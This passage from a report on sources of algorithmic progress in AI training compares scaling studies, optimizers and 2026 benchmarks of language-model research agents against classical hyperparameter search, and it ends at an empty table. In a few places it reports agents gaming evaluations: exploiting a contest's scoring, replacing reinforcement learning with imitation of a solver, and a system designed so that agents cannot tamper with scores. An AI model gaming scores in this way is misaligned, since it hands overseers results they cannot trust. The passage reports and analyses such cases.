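Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla's rule and 2.6-fold to all the scale-invariant changes together, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The factors multiply, so the team compares their logarithms. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and Chinchilla's rule, account for 88% of the total. An earlier study of hundreds of published models estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

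### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

A laboratory can appear to make steady exponential progress in algorithms without inventing anything after the first year. If it trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times more compute than the year before and changes nothing else, its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute. It is equally correct to compare the model with ordinary Transformers, in which case it stays twice as efficient and the rate of progress is zero.

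Historical trends can mislead both sides of the debate for this reason. Progress that looks like a steady flow of discoveries, which agents could speed up, may come from one old discovery becoming more valuable as computers grow. Attributing that progress to compute alone would leave out the discovery it depended on.

The constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier papers, is doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of these models over ordinary ones grows with the compute budget, and Forethought cites the paper's estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. If this is right, scale-dependent ideas account for an even larger share of past progress.

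### Long extrapolations, data and post-training

The models in these experiments were tiny and read sequences of only 128 tokens. Estimating the gain at 2023 compute budgets requires extrapolating more than 10,000-fold, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. A more serious possibility is that nobody has worked out how to scale LSTMs properly. Researchers took years to find good settings for Transformers, and LSTMs might have a better exponent if they received the same effort.

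The experiments also left out improvements in training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han argue that work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting it onto more chips, and that a comparison at a fixed small budget misses this. They also report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many of the data improvements seem like ones automated researchers could find by training on different collections and seeing which model does better.

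Post-training, which follows pretraining and includes most reinforcement learning, is harder to assess. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent, because a model must succeed some of the time before training can reward its successes. It acknowledges that nobody has measured f(C) for this kind of training.

### Do better optimizers keep their advantage?

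Researchers have tested optimizers at larger sizes more carefully than other algorithmic changes. The main alternative to AdamW is Muon, published in 2024. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a matrix of weights as a unit and reshapes each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many claimed improvements came from weak baselines. They found that raising the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which matched the entire speedup claimed for several new optimizers. They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For the smaller models, they tuned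 every setting of every optimizer, one at a time, until nothing improved.

No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and another matrix-based method, Soap, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark results. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For a fixed model size, however, the advantage of the matrix-based methods increased with the amount of data. The gain can therefore depend on whether a laboratory uses its extra compute for more parameters or more text, which a single curve f(C) does not show.

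The study also included Lion, the AutoML optimizer that had reportedly cut the cost of training language models by up to half. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, Lion was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, and its disadvantage widened as models grew. Its reported gain in language-model pretraining therefore seems to mostly disappear.

The decline in Muon's advantage is less certain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same range of model shapes and found that Muon, Soap and a third method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and weight decay changed with network size according to particular rules. When the team kept these settings constant, the advantage quickly vanished.

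Such disagreements arise easily because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly poor settings in the large models are enough to hide a real gain. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters, but the sweep covered AdamW, not Muon.

The prediction for 7 billion parameters deserves little weight. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) showed that separate scaling laws for each optimizer are unstable. Leaving out one training run could change the fitted constants drastically while barely moving the curve over the range the runs covered. The paper's alternative gives all optimizers the same exponents and lets them differ only by constant factors, which made extrapolation much more accurate.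 But it can't test whether the gains are constant, because it assumes they are. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that exponents did differ between optimizers in a simple regression model, where a stand-in for Muon had an exponent of 0.31 and a stand-in for AdamW had 0.16. The paper leaves open whether this difference carries over to real language models.

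Several of the researchers behind the 2025 comparison then found a way to restore the lost advantage. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that ordinary Muon needs only about 10% less data than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. They then added a method they call Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix so that training can change only its direction. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way also reached a lower loss than one trained with AdamW, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

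Laboratories have adopted Muon while the argument continues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with it. Their developers presumably think that it helps far beyond 7 billion parameters, but the size of the benefit cannot be inferred from adoption alone.

It seems that an idea can still be good even if its gain fades with scale. Sometimes it needs new settings or a companion change at each larger size. Finding these takes a lot of work, and the results are easy to score, so it is a promising job for research agents. There is also more of this work to do as compute grows.

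An untuned baseline can also make a gain look larger than it is. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) re-examined a proposal to weaken Muon's weight decay during training. The change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but by only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. The smaller gain grew with model size over an eightfold range, but the largest model used only 15 million parameters per input. An agent that judges an edit against an untuned baseline could easily report the larger figure. The edit would still lower the score in a five-minute run, but a person could have got nearly all of the benefit by adjusting one existing setting, and Xin found that the best value of that setting changes with model size.

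### Gains that reverse

The clearest case of a gain that vanishes as compute grows involves data rather than algorithms. Laboratories usually filter text from the web to remove repetitive or low-quality pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with training on filtered versions of those samples. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text. Unfiltered text was the worst choice when compute was low, but it beat all five filters when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the data. Large models even learned something from documents whose words the team had shuffled.

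Mohri and colleagues cite Sutton, and the result fits his account well because the filters contain people's ideas about good text. But they predict that the unfiltered version of one 240-trillion-token collection may become the better choice only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, an increase that would take about six and a half years at 4.1-fold growth a year. A laboratory that stopped filtering today because of the bitter lesson would probably train worse models for most of that time.

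*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports similar reversals in reinforcement learning, where methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot because different methods level off at different ceilings. It proposes estimating a method's ceiling by fitting a curve to the early part of training, so that researchers can often reject methods that won't scale before completing a full run.

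A gain can also depend on how it is measured. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models had trained on enough text, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, the reversal came with less text per parameter. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in diffusion models that generate images and video, Muon kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of the benefit in elapsed time. An agent that optimizes pretraining loss for a fixed number of steps would miss both problems. A fixed time limit, as in *autoresearch*, at least accounts for the slower steps.

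### Minor improvements and rare discoveries

Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a laboratory still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to match an early Transformer. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the laboratory would have been just over four years behind, and the delay would have lengthened with every further increase in compute. In this instance, research determined how much performance a laboratory could get from its compute, whereas the case against treats the two as rivals. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since the Transformer is exactly the kind of general method he expects to win, but researchers still had to invent it.

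The case against is much stronger if agents find only minor improvements. Suppose each is worth a factor of 1.17, as SwiGLU is. If the gains multiplied fully, nine a year would match the growth of compute. If they overlapped as much as the four changes to the Transformer did, it would take between 12 and 40. Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that people publish useful changes far more slowly than that. Agents might reach that rate because they can run far more trials, but a laboratory with only a handful of such findings a year would get most of its progress from growth in compute.

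For agents to matter more than this, they would need to find methods whose gains grow with compute, and small experiments are badly suited to finding them. For example, a new method might need twice as much compute as the old one in a five-minute run, but have a gain that rises as C^0.28, where C is compute. It would break even at about 12 times the compute and be roughly 24 times as efficient at a million times the compute. A loop that keeps only the edits that improve the five-minute score would discard this method. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and warn that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

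An agent can look for rising gains by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Runs at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest budget use 111 times as much compute as the smallest run alone, so an agent with a fixed allowance could examine fewer than a hundredth as many ideas. Dropping ideas that look weak after the first run would save most of that compute, but it would also discard ideas whose gains start small and grow with scale. When the early part of a run predicts the rest, the agent can instead save compute by fitting curves to partial runs, as in the reinforcement-learning work.

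Growing compute may also make the search easier. Forethought argues that scale-dependent discoveries become more obvious as experiments get larger. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that a researcher with little judgement would notice. Judgement is often agents' weak point, so they might benefit more than people, but only in laboratories that let them run large experiments.

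## Controlled comparisons of language-model agents with classical search

Karpathy dismissed older architecture search as useless compared with a language model that can write any code. In 2026, several teams tested such claims by giving agents and classical AutoML methods the same task and similar amounts of compute. Classical methods did better when both could only adjust a fixed list of settings, but agents won easily when good results required changes outside that list. The experiments also provide some evidence on whether agents improve with larger models and more trials, which the case for automation requires.

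### Tuning a small language model

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on the *autoresearch* task. Most of the methods could change only 14 settings in Karpathy's training script, such as the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200 chip, in five-minute trials, and the team ran each method three times. They did not count the language models' response time, which favoured the models.

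The two classical methods that matter most here are CMA-ES, the bell-curve method described earlier, and TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator). TPE keeps one statistical model of the settings that scored well and another of those that scored badly, and tries settings that fit the first much better than the second.

Karpathy's default settings scored about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better. TPE reached 0.9768 and CMA-ES 0.9785. An agent based on Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached only 0.9904 when tuning the same 14 settings, worse than the 0.9873 from random search. Its steps from one trial to the next were too small, averaging about a seventh the size of TPE's. Two other methods based on the same model had the opposite problem. They ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE, even though they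 had information about which earlier trials had failed.

A version of the timid agent with only 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the larger one, so model size made no difference to tuning a fixed list. It mattered a great deal when the agent could rewrite the training script:

| Language model | Editing the code alone | In the hybrid, Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9910 | 0.9766 |
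| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 | 0.9763 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 | 0.9767 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free editing narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it, even with frontier models. Their data only weakly support the claim that a gap remains, because with three runs each, Opus 4.6 tied with TPE and CMA-ES. It was 0.0002 behind TPE, a tenth of the typical variation between repeated runs, and ahead of CMA-ES on average.

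Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, did best. CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the centre and shape of the distribution that produced it, and the best and most recent results. It may then substitute its own settings, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and attention over long stretches of text in every layer. The language model changed these to a batch of 64, which suits the chip better, and short-range attention, which needs less memory. This gave the best result so far in that run.

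The source of Centaur's advantage is unclear. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model accounted for 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were slightly less productive than those of CMA-ES. It may have helped mainly by preventing bad runs, since results varied much less between runs than with CMA-ES alone. Relying on the model too much was harmful. When the 27-billion-parameter model took over 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, barely better than the default. The smallest model, used on 10% of trials, reached 0.9744, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at the usual 30%, although the team ran these variations only twice.

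Like Deep Blue, Centaur combines general search with human knowledge, which its language model learned from training text. It is unclear from Sutton's account whether better methods would eventually replace the search or the human knowledge.

The study probably understates what agents could do by late 2026. The language models had no tools, so they had to return a complete new training script in one reply without running any of it first. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that letting a model run code and inspect files made more difference than any other change they tried. The classical methods had human help. A program extracted the 14 settings by collecting the variables that Karpathy had written in capital letters, so he had already decided what was worth tuning. The team then set most of the ranges by hand. Every trial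 trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes, so the results cannot show whether any method's choices would help a large model.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Agents that only adjust numbers offer little that CMA-ES, a classical search algorithm, doesn't. Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that language-model agents do more. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find the best way to detect collisions in dashcam clips, using 3,227 H100 GPU-hours. Each experiment combined a pretrained backbone network that describes the frames, an encoder network that follows changes over time, and training settings. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting settings that vary continuously.

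Li grouped 838 of the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = (variation between the groups' average scores) / (total variation in scores)

Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and differences within each architecture accounted for the other 6%. However, some architectures had many more experiments than others. When Li took ten experiments from each, architecture's share fell to 50%.

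η² depends more on the problem than on the searcher, so neither figure shows that the agents were good at choosing architectures. Li found a share of 75% on a second set of collision videos, using 31 configurations chosen at random, with no agent involved. Nearly all of the effect on the first set also came from one decision, whether to use V-JEPA 2, the best backbone, which was trained on video while the others were trained on still images. Among the experiments that used it, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. Choosing a video network for a task about motion is sensible, but the agents spent about ten days on image networks first.

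The comparison with random search is also less favourable to the agents than it looks. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), and a random search that started from scratch reached 0.965. But Li counted only experiments that finished after the last major bug fix, and by then the agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments and discovered V-JEPA 2.

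TPE and random selection did better than the agents when they drew from the configurations the agents had generated. After 500 draws, TPE had reached 0.995 and random selection 0.994, compared with 0.990 for the agents' own sequence. This does not count against the agents either, because if the agents improved with experience, their best ideas came late, and shuffling would bring some of those ideas forward.

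Li's convergence result is more discouraging. The best score after N experiments roughly followed

best(N) = a − b · N^(−c)

where a is the limit the search approaches and c was 0.11. Halving the remaining distance to the limit at that rate takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 550, times as many experiments. The random search had an exponent of 0.77, so it needed only about 2.5 times as many, but it was approaching a lower limit of 0.976 instead of 0.994. The formula also fits fairly well when the experiments are in random order, so the exact exponent deserves little trust. Steeply diminishing returns are plausible all the same, especially for a score that was already close to its maximum.

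Human debugging made a larger visible difference. Because of one bug, 8,730 experiments used a contaminated test set, and another bug made the program ignore the agents' choice of loss function. The best recorded score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 over three days as people fixed four such bugs. The agents could repair experiments that crashed, succeeding on the first attempt in 52 of 64 cases, but they kept interpreting results from experiments that had not done what they asked.

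Li's agents mostly searched a predefined set of options, much as AutoML systems did in the 2010s. They occasionally went beyond that set, as when they proposed feeding the features from three backbones into one model. The best version of that design came tenth overall.

### Changing how a model learns

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of research. They chose ten research repositories, each with a different type of training algorithm, and asked agents to improve the algorithm. An agent had four hours on one B300 chip to change the code and test it with a measure of success that took little compute. The team then ran the changed code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use. They ran the original code under the same conditions for comparison.

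A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the original algorithm, and 1 means that it reached the best value the measure allows. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them made the model worse. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, so it closed (0.250 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 17%, of the distance from 0.1 to 1. This percentage understates the improvement because the top of the scale is often out of reach. On one task, a score of 1 would require a model to predict every word of its test text with certainty.

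The team used a language model to sort the changes into two types. The first type covers settings for a run, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The second covers how the model learns, through its objective, update rule, training signal or data. Of 263 submissions, 141 contained only changes of the first type. The 122 that also changed how the model learned averaged a score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

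More than half of the submissions stayed close to what AutoML already did, and they gained less than those that changed the learning algorithm. But stronger models were more likely to change the algorithm, so their general ability may explain part of the difference.

One task also accounts for some of it. Its original code used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve board puzzles. Five of the 29 configurations of model and reasoning effort reached a perfect score, with submissions that used a program to work out the best moves and trained the puzzle-solving model to copy them. This clever shortcut replaces learning from experience with imitation of a solver, the opposite of what Sutton recommends. Without this task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

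Other changes were closer to what a researcher might do. One repository shrinks a language model by deleting some of its weights in a single pass. An agent changed the rule for choosing which weights to delete, then retrained the remaining ones to imitate the original model. This reduced perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. The agent also traced a very bad early result to a step that had overwritten the first layer's input.

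Average scores generally rose with model quality and reasoning effort. Among the GPT-5.6 models, they ranged from 0.117 for the cheapest, Luna, to 0.191 for the most expensive, Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.145, well below Opus 5. From the lowest reasoning effort to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Opus 5, however, did best at medium effort, scoring 0.288, compared with 0.190 and 0.225 at the two highest settings.

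Chi and colleagues say that the agents in Ferreira's study behaved like hyperparameter search and lost to CMA-ES and TPE. This overstates the result for Opus 4.6, which beat one of these methods and tied with the other. Chi and colleagues' own benchmark cannot show how agents compare with classical methods, because it has no classical tuner. Some repositories may have had poor settings that TPE would have fixed quickly. The benchmark also has no human researcher for comparison, and each configuration attempted each task only once.

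### Nine ways to make training cheaper

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a classical tuner, which finished last. Each search started from Karpathy's training script but had to minimize one of nine quantities, such as model size or training time, instead of the model's loss. It also had to keep the loss below a threshold and other quantities within limits. A search had 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training on an A100 chip.

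The team compared TPE with six scaffolds based on Claude Opus 5. The simplest, sequential search, keeps one program, tries one change at a time, and adopts the change if it helps. It came second among the six, and the gap between it and TPE was large:

| Cost to minimize | Starting program | TPE | Opus 5, sequential search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| Text needed to reach the threshold (millions of tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
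| Training time to reach the threshold (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Computation per token (millions of FLOP) | 239 | 100 | 57 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

TPE could make the network shallower or narrower, but only the agents could invent a different way of building it. In one search with a looser quality threshold, an agent replaced eight separate blocks with a single block applied eight times, and let the model learn how much weight to give each pass. Other agents shared parts of the attention mechanism between layers or found ways to store less information during training. Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 such findings.

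Hyperparameter optimization does not find ideas like these. But many of them resemble published research, including work on looped Transformers, so they are better evidence that agents can adapt existing ideas than that they can come up with new ones. Adapting existing ideas still covers a lot of research, since people also get most of their ideas from other people's papers.

The team took six programs that agents had found in ten-minute experiments and trained them for an hour. Halfway through, they had reached a given quality with about 28–43% less time, text or updates than the starting program, depending on the goal. By the end, all six performed worse than the starting program. In at least two, the learning rate had fallen almost to zero before the half-hour mark because the agents had tuned it for short runs. A researcher could easily correct this, but an automatic loop that promotes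 short-run winners would first have to detect the problem.

In another test, an agent received a library of the earlier discoveries and searched for a better model using runs of up to an hour. It reduced the final score from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte without making the model larger. None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the starting program, while all 25 in the last round did. The team compared the result with the original program, not with an equally long search without the library, so part of the gain may have come just from trying 305 candidates.

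The benchmark is weaker evidence about progress between generations of models, because the two it used, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, came out about two months apart. Opus 5 did better on eight of the nine goals with sequential search, but Astra did better on five with GEAR, an evolutionary scaffold. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with Astra, when it stopped after an average of only 30 experiments. Because results vary this much with the pairing of model and scaffold, it is risky to rank either from one set of runs.

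### Whether agents need a hand-built search

Many research agents combine a learned model with a hand-written search procedure. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a fixed evolutionary rule selects which earlier programs the language model sees, and the model only proposes the next one. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) argue that this rule is the kind of hand-designed structure that Sutton expects general methods to overtake. In their system, the agent decides which earlier attempts to read, what to try and when to abandon an approach. A database records every attempt, and a separate server scores the results so that the agent cannot tamper with them.

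AgentDiscover and four other systems, all using Opus 5, worked on a programming problem from Anthropic in which a program must run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. With $25 of model use, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 steps, better than any of the others reached with $118. It eventually reached 960, compared with 1,098 for the best rival, EvoX. On 11 problems in mathematics and computer systems, with Opus 4.6 and at most 100 candidates, it was best or tied for best every time. Its bound for the Erdős overlap problem was 0.38077, lower than the 0.380862 that the memory-based system found.

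Giving the agent control of the search was not enough by itself. CORAL, one of the rivals, also does this, but its result of 1,148 steps on the processor problem was worse than that of EvoX, which changes its search strategy only when a fixed rule triggers it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's advantage over CORAL to better management of what the agent reads and remembers. When they replaced AgentDiscover's database with ordinary files, a new session needed 1.4 times as many calls to the language model before its first submission. AgentDiscover also clears the agent's context when the agent gets stuck, and can use a second agent to write advice based on earlier sessions. With this advice, the next session beat the previous best within two attempts in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without it.

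People designed all of these parts, but the parts contain no knowledge about fast programs or overlap problems, and the agent can use them in any way. They therefore seem closer to Sutton's "meta-methods" than to the chess knowledge in Deep Blue.

The experiments provide limited evidence about AI research. They cover optimization problems with automatic scoring, not the training of language models. Most of the main results come from single runs, although AgentDiscover also had the better average on all nine tasks that the team repeated. More importantly, the main comparisons use only one model for each task, so they don't answer the question of whether an agent-run search scales better than a fixed one. To answer it, the team would have to run both kinds of search with a weak model and a strong one and see whether the gap between the searches was wider with the strong model.

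Brilliantov and colleagues came closer to that test. They used 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle and gave each scaffold 24 hours on one A100. With GLM 5.2, a strong open model, one long session with a few basic tools won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published scaffolds. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate scaffold called MLEvolve was ahead on average, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Sutton would predict this pattern, in which hand-built structure helps a weak model but becomes unnecessary with a stronger one.

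Extra structure could even hurt performance. In a subset of 14 competitions, the single session won medals 56% of the time, while three parallel sessions that could message one another won them 33% of the time. Brilliantov and colleagues also found that the single session built one complete solution early and spent the rest of its day on what was in effect hyperparameter search, except that the agent edited code instead of changing numbers.

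Other comparisons also found that added complexity did not reliably help. In *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 research tasks, a simple loop of the *autoresearch* type had an average improvement of 0.192, against 0.193 for the most complex tree search. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that a minimal scaffold outperformed more elaborate ones, and that weaker models did much worse in all of them. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 search designs on three mathematical problems, using four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and more than 3.1 million model responses. No design was reliably best, and full versions of OpenEvolve, a popular evolutionary system, generally did worse than simpler alternatives.

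The scaffold still matters for some models. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a structured search raised GPT-5's success rate on computer-vision tasks from 6.5% to 23.9%, but it did not help Claude Sonnet 4, whose success rate was 27.2% without it. The more recent *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that developer-supplied procedures still affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, mostly on interactive puzzles and mazes.

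Agents might eventually write their own scaffolds, as Hu and colleagues' meta agent did on a small scale. A recent attempt with a much stronger model went poorly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, when asked to improve the study's research scaffold after a set of failed pilot runs, put too much weight on a single run and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. The agents had been making the same mistakes in their research.

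### Where the results agree and clash

TPE nearly won in March 2026 but finished last in October, in studies that used versions of the same training script. The results are compatible because Karpathy's settings cover much of what lowers the loss in five minutes but little of what makes a model radically smaller or cheaper. The October agents were also newer and could run code before submitting it. Since the goal, tools and models all changed between the studies, it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to better models. Running Opus 5 with tools on Ferreira's original task would do much to clarify this.

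Findings differ on how agents use their freedom. In *Auto-Research Arena*, they often redesigned the network. In *AI4AI-Bench*, most submissions left the learning algorithm unchanged, although changing it was associated with better scores. The Kaggle agent spent most of its time on refinement. One explanation is that agents prefer safe adjustments unless the goal clearly requires structural changes. The effect of reasoning effort in *AI4AI-Bench* suggests that this caution depends partly on how much the agent reasons and is not a fixed limit on its ability.

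The evidence on scale is similarly mixed. Larger models helped when agents could write code, but hardly at all when they could only choose numbers from a list. This supports the case for automation, since AI research mostly involves writing code. More time and more experiments seem to have helped less. Progress in Li's search became very slow, and in the Kaggle competitions it levelled off after the first 5 to 10 of the 24 hours. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four parallel agents reached good solutions sooner than one but achieved about the same results for the same money. This finding doesn't yet show the falling returns that Lambert expects from much larger numbers of agents.

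Small differences in any of these rankings deserve caution. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five problems. On one problem, the strategy that looked worst with one starting attempt was the best with forty. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that rerunning the winning programs eliminated a fivefold advantage on one task, along with the ranking based on it. AgentDiscover's developers found a similar flaw in a signal-processing test, where correcting the scoring reduced their result from 0.926 to 0.795.

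Agents and classical search may also stop being competitors, because an agent that can run code can run TPE or CMA-ES whenever a problem comes down to choosing numbers. AgentDiscover's agents already do something similar. In three of eight sessions that the team examined, the agent began by querying its database for the best attempt based on each idea. This is the selection rule of MAP-Elites, a classical evolutionary algorithm, and nobody had told the agent to use it.

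## What research agents have contributed in laboratories and open projects

Agents have produced measurable improvements in AI training since at least May 2025. Most of the published improvements come from small models, where trials need little compute, and few people have reported how much such improvements help in a full-sized training run. Evidence on the overall pace of progress comes mainly from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose accounts differ.

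### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026, Karpathy let *autoresearch* run for two days. Kahn reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and it trained 11% faster.

This does test transfer, but only across one step up in size. The 20 changes were worth about half a percent each on average, but a single figure for all of them can't show whether a few produced most of the gain or whether some had stopped helping.

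Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same loop overnight on a model that used company data, and reported a 19% gain in performance from 37 experiments. Such a large gain from so few trials suggests that the original model had a lot of room for tuning. Karpathy's script was 630 lines long, orders of magnitude shorter than the training code of a frontier model. He acknowledged that the work becomes much more complicated at scale, but called it "just engineering".

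### Recursive's three results

In the July 2026 talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) presented three results from the automated research system built by his company, Recursive. The first used Karpathy's five-minute task. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had already brought the score down to 0.9372 bits per byte, not counting entries that exploited the scoring. Recursive's system reached 0.9109 after a day or two of research, tested with ten random seeds. Its version needs about 1.3 times less training to match the earlier score.

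One of the system's discoveries was a new way to give the attention layers information about which tokens tend to occur together. The model has tables of learned vectors for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. It looks up the vectors for the most recent combination and mixes them into the attention calculation, with a learned gate controlling how much. The method takes little computation. It changes the model's design and so goes beyond tuning, although it resembles existing techniques.

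The search used H100 chips and the final test used newer B200s, which suggests that at least some of the changes carry over from one chip to another. The tables may help a small network more than a large one, because a small network that trains for five minutes has little time to learn common word combinations. Socher's slide comparing the three results has no figure for a larger model.

The second result came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. People, often working with AI, had set 83 records in it over more than a year. Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a gain Socher described as similar to or larger than recent human improvements. The contest's official timing was still pending.

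The third result concerned kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. SOL-ExecBench has 235 kernel-writing tasks taken from real workloads. A score of 0.5 matches an optimized version in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware. Recursive raised the best average score from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to that limit.

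Scale is less of a worry with kernels, because a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time regardless of what the model learns from it. The benefit depends on how much of a training run the kernel takes up.

### AlphaEvolve in Gemini's training

The clearest example of a gain at full scale comes from Google, which announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to figures from the announcement quoted by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

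The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. Even so, a 1% saving on a $1 billion training run would be worth $10 million, far more than most searches cost.

METR also quotes a later example from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and the resulting improvements made text generation over 15% more efficient. This saves compute when people use the model, not when OpenAI pretrains it. Reinforcement learning and research agents also generate a great deal of text, so the improvement could reduce the compute that research needs too. In the passage METR quotes, OpenAI credits the model with running the work but doesn't say who had the ideas.

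### The size of the gains

To make these gains easier to compare, the table converts them into growth in training compute, using the rate of 4.1-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues' study.

| Contribution | Setting | Gain | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
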